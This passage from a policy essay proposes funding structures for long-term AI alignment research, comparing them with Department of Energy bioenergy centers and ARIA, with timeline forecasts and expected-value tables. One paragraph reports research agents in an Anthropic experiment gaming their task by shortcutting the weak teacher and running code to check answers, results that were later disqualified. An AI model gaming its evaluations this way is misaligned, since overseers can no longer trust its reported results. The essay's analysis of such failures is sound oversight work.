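In its 2016 call, the Department of Energy promised outside reviewers chosen for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest. Such reviewers are much harder to find in alignment, because many of the people best able to judge the work are employed by AI companies, which may be users, funders or critics of the team under review. A panel could include security researchers, statisticians and experimental psychologists, who can spot a bad test even if they have never trained a model.

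Reviewers will also face far more results than a bioenergy panel did, and some will be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. In Anthropic's experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each math problem was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another found that it could run a piece of code to see whether it worked. Anthropic caught and disqualified both results.

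Chen and colleagues used some safeguards that a funder could require of human teams too. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before it saw any result, and could not revise the paper afterward. A separate AI system checked that the code did what the paper described. A funder could also give an independent group a small contract to rerun a sample of each team's experiments. The bioenergy program had no equivalent to these reruns, because regrowing seventeen years of switchgrass would have been too expensive.

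The timing of reviews carries over better. The theory and the medical evidence both favor a lenient early review and a demanding later one, so a five-year award might have an advisory review in its second year and a decisive one in its fourth.

### Changing the target

The Department took more than three years to replace ethanol as the centers' focus, from the 2014 workshop to the start of the new awards. An alignment funder can't wait that long for a new competition before changing its research goals.

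ARIA changed course in a few conversations. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the program's director, David Dalrymple, told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. One of them, the agency's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive did too after a call.

ARIA's decision does fairly well on the checks that separate a justified change from drift. Its staff had new evidence, since the last four or five leading models had all beaten their expectations. They also ended some work, which the Department largely failed to do, and admitted that part of the old plan had not worked out. Ammann, by then the program's director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 replacement plan, that the program had hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate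 only behind mathematically verified safeguards, but that such an agreement had become less likely to come in time to matter.

ARIA does worse on who made the choice, because insiders made it without an outside workshop or a new contest. The new goals are also broader, extending to secure software, computer hardware and scientific modeling. The aim of an international agreement has been replaced by improving society's resilience, which is harder to measure. The centers' goals broadened in much the same way.

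A funder can move as fast as ARIA and still keep some of the Department's safeguards. It could let its director stop a line of work immediately, but require a published account, within, say, 60 days, of what that work achieved. It could also ask outsiders to comment before it commits the money to a new goal.

### A rule for ending work

The 2016 call required each center to have a way of closing unproductive projects, but let the center's leaders decide which projects were unproductive. This did limited damage in bioenergy, where a project that fell behind could usually catch up. In alignment, a project can be going well and still be pointless because an AI system can now do the same work in an afternoon.

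Before renewing any project with a measurable goal, the funder could give the same goal to a team of AI agents. In Chen and colleagues' setup, five agents worked for up to 48 hours at about $4 an hour each, so a trial would cost at most about $960, plus graphics processor rental for training. If the agents matched the project's result, the project should end and its staff should move to something the agents can't do.

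The test doesn't work for theory or other research that can't be scored. For that work, the funder would have to rely on failed predictions and judgment. The funder should also promise in writing that closing a project will not count against the people who ran it, because otherwise few people will volunteer to close one.

### Independence from AI companies

Companies gave the centers very little money, and the fuel business had no control over what researchers could study, since anyone can plant switchgrass. BP's withdrawal from its institute at Berkeley showed the risk of relying on a main funder that is also the main customer.

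The case for independent money is stronger in alignment than in bioenergy. A fuel company has no reason to suppress a better enzyme, but an AI company might not want anyone to publish evidence that its newest model hides its aims under pressure. Companies sometimes publish unflattering results, as Anthropic did when it reported that its agents' method had not worked on a production model. But outsiders cannot know which results a company withheld, and the October 2026 firings at OpenAI may make its remaining staff more careful about talking to them.

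ARIA's cancelled grant contains a useful model. ARIA had made the £18 million conditional on governance strong enough to tie the organization's decisions to the public purpose of the program, and it intended the money for a nonprofit. A funder of long awards could set similar conditions:

- The team can publish without a company's approval, after a fixed period, such as 30 days, in which the company may raise security concerns.
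- No single AI company supplies more than a modest share of the team's income, counting free computing power at its list price.
- The team discloses any staff member's shares in AI companies or job offers from them.

Complete separation from AI companies would make it harder for alignment researchers to understand the problems those companies face. In its 2016 call, the Department wanted center researchers to understand industry's roadblocks in depth. Fuel companies' roadblocks, such as dirty bales of corn stover, were easy for outsiders to see, but many of the problems in training and monitoring advanced models occur inside the companies that build them. Staff exchanges would help, provided the team's salaries don't depend on the exchanges.

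### Access to models and computing power

The Joint Genome Institute reserved sequencing capacity for the centers, and that arrangement is worth copying for alignment research. A government could reserve time on a public supercomputer for alignment teams, or a group of foundations could buy computing time in bulk. Either would protect a team's access to computing in a year when its main budget fell.

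The Department owned its sequencing laboratory, but no alignment funder owns a leading AI model. Researchers can do a great deal with open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. Even Anthropic uses them for all the projects in its fellowship program, including both studies described here. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they started with. But Anthropic's failed test on a production model suggests that some results will not transfer to such models, and a team without access to them could not find out which.

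A company can also restrict access to a model suddenly, even for its own staff. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, and it restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59 percent. Most of it went to other models, so the total barely changed. An outside team could hardly expect better access than OpenAI's own researchers had.

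A long award should treat computing power and model access as separate promises from separate sources. It should also specify a fallback, usually the strongest open-weight model available, so that losing an agreement would delay a project but not end it. To support long-term records, the funder can ask companies to keep old models available to approved researchers for the term of the award. Where the weights are open, the team can store a copy, as the Great Lakes center does with part of every deep soil core.

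### The objection from time

Everything so far assumes there will be time to use the results. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it reported that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can handle well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Its research organization was then running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

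In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at over 50 percent, and gave 65 percent as a provisional figure, according to Digg. Legg defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the thinking tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expects full AGI, which would include devising new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

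If these forecasts are right, long awards look slow. If a funder published a call in January 2027 and followed the Department's 2016 timetable, work would begin in September 2028, six months after OpenAI's target date, and a five-year award would run to 2033.

Results could come too late in two ways. AI researchers might answer the question first, which would waste some of the funder's money. Or developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone has the answer, which would be much worse. A funder worried about the second case should put more money into work that is usable now, even if it is less ambitious.

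#### Forecasts are uncertain

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and their six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months.

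Stretching OpenAI's 18-month target by the same factor gives a rough estimate of March 2028 to March 2031. That range is wide enough to make a five-year award reasonable, but an award whose first useful result arrives in its tenth year would probably come too late.

A funder also has to ask in which futures its money would do the most good. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, separates this question from how likely each future is. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for concentrating on the near term because short timelines are riskier and because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. But money spent on training people and building institutions takes years to produce results, so it is worth more if timelines are long. Nobody has good data on which futures offer the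 most leverage, so a funder who bets everything on one timeline is relying on a guess.

#### Teams and half-finished work keep their value

A long-lived team is also useful if AI systems take over much of the research, because people will have to check it. OpenAI reported that, among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once in over half. Researchers who have spent five years designing tests for hidden aims would be well placed to check the work.

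Vladimir Nesov goes further in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), arguing that even a hopelessly incomplete line of research could direct future AI systems doing research toward a question they might otherwise neglect. Without it, people would have to rely more on those systems' judgment about what to study.

The obvious reply to Nesov is that half a theory is worth something, but the people writing it could have been making current models safer. Evidence from automated research also weighs somewhat against Nesov's view. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs of their agents a human researcher's idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the two sets performed about equally well. Those problems had a clear score, so an agent could discard a bad start within hours. A good human starting point may matter much more on questions without a score,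 where agents can't correct themselves this way. No experiment has tested that yet.

#### A long award can contain short projects

This is the most convincing reply, and the bioenergy centers already work this way. The Center for Bioenergy Innovation has ten teams under one five-year award, and each team's leader presents its progress every year. ARIA's program, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, likewise funds speculative theory alongside applications of what AI can do today.

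Suppose a team on a five-year award finishes one project a year, and each year there is a 15 percent chance that events make its unfinished projects useless. It would still deliver about three useful results on average (0.85 + 0.72 + 0.61 + 0.52 + 0.44). If the chance were 50 percent, it would deliver about one.

### A worked example

Some questions can't be cut into yearly pieces, and for those the terms of the money matter more. Consider a question that yields nothing until somebody has worked on it for nine or ten years. The chance that a useful answer arrives in time is:

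(chance of each renewal)<sup>number of renewals</sup> × (1 − yearly chance of being too late)<sup>years</sup>

If, for illustration, each renewal of a three-year grant has a 30 percent chance, work that needs two renewals to last nine years has a 9 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3) of lasting that long. Work on five-year awards needs only one renewal to last ten years, and if that renewal has an 80 percent chance, so does the work.

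Both renewal rates are defensible. About a fifth of the lead investigators in the short-grant program for bioenergy crops won a second award, though some surely never applied for one. None of the institutions that lead bioenergy centers has lost its place so far, so 80 percent is, if anything, too low for a program like the centers.

If there is also a 15 percent chance each year that the answer comes too late, the nine-year line succeeds with probability 0.09 × 0.85<sup>9</sup> = 0.02 and the ten-year line with probability 0.8 × 0.85<sup>10</sup> = 0.16. A three-year project needs no renewal, so it succeeds with probability 0.85<sup>3</sup> = 0.61.

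The ten-year line uses nine years of funding on average, because it has a one-in-five chance of ending after five years. The same money would pay for three short projects in a row, which would deliver 0.61 + 0.38 + 0.23 = 1.22 timely results. The ten-year answer is the better use of the money only if it is worth at least 1.22 ÷ 0.157 = 7.8 times as much as a typical short result.

| Yearly chance of being too late | Three-year project | Nine-year line, three-year grants | Ten-year line, five-year awards | How many short results the ten-year answer must be worth |
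|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 100 percent | 9 percent | 80 percent | 3.8 |
| 5 percent | 86 percent | 6 percent | 48 percent | 4.6 |
| 15 percent | 61 percent | 2 percent | 16 percent | 7.8 |
| 30 percent | 34 percent | 0.4 percent | 2 percent | 22 |
| 50 percent | 13 percent | 0.02 percent | 0.08 percent | 180 |

The right row depends on whose forecast a funder believes. The commenter on *Broad timelines* gave a 25 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five, or an annual chance of 11 to 13 percent. Legg's estimate of over 50 percent by the end of 2027 implies an annual chance of nearly 50 percent or more. But he was forecasting an agent that can do most people's thinking tasks, and human answers might still be very useful to alignment research after that.

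In every row, the secure award beats the chain of short grants by at least a factor of four, so short timelines are a reason to take on fewer long questions, not to fund them with short grants. At 5 percent a year, a funder could reasonably back several questions that will take a decade. At 30 percent, it would need an answer worth 22 ordinary ones, which few applicants can promise.

The table gives unfinished work no value, which is harsh if Nesov is even partly right. If long and short projects alike kept a fifth of their value when they stopped early or finished late, the ten-year answer in the 15 percent row would need to be worth 4.8 short results instead of 7.8.

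### A mixed portfolio

The Department of Energy describes its centers as a portfolio of different strategies aimed at one problem. An alignment funder also needs to vary the length of its awards. The split below is a starting point, based on judgment, for someone who puts the yearly chance of being too late at about 15 percent.

| Part | Share of budget | Terms | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
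| Short projects | 45 percent | Up to a year, with decisions in weeks | Tests of current models; known failures with clear scores |
| Team awards | 35 percent | Five years, renewable, with salaries committed at the start | Theory, new kinds of test, checking research done by AI systems |
| Long records | 5 percent | Ten years | The same measurements on every generation of models, and an archive |
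| Reserve | 15 percent | Released as needed | Computing power, sudden changes of direction |

On a budget of $120 million a year, the most the Department planned to spend on its centers, the team awards would total $42 million. That would support eight teams, twice the number of bioenergy centers, at a little over $5 million each. The long records would get a generous $6 million, and a funder should protect them more firmly than the rest of the budget.

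If a funder comes to expect faster progress, it should first stop approving new ten-year questions, then move money from new team awards to short projects. It should keep existing teams in place and let them change what they work on. If progress slows, the funder can use the reserve to pay for more ten-year questions.

The portfolio can fail while every individual grant looks healthy, so the funder should decide in advance which warning signs to watch for. If all the teams meet all their milestones for two years, they are probably choosing easy ones. If the five-year teams are publishing the same kind of work as the one-year projects, the longer terms are giving them security without changing their research. A team whose results AI agents can match in a weekend has picked the wrong problem, and a funder that has closed no projects in two years probably isn't checking for failing ones.

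The funder should also worry if company reviews start to delay a team's papers, or if a developer withdraws a model before it has been measured for the long record. It should find out how many of the short projects' results any developer has used, and publish the number even if it is zero.
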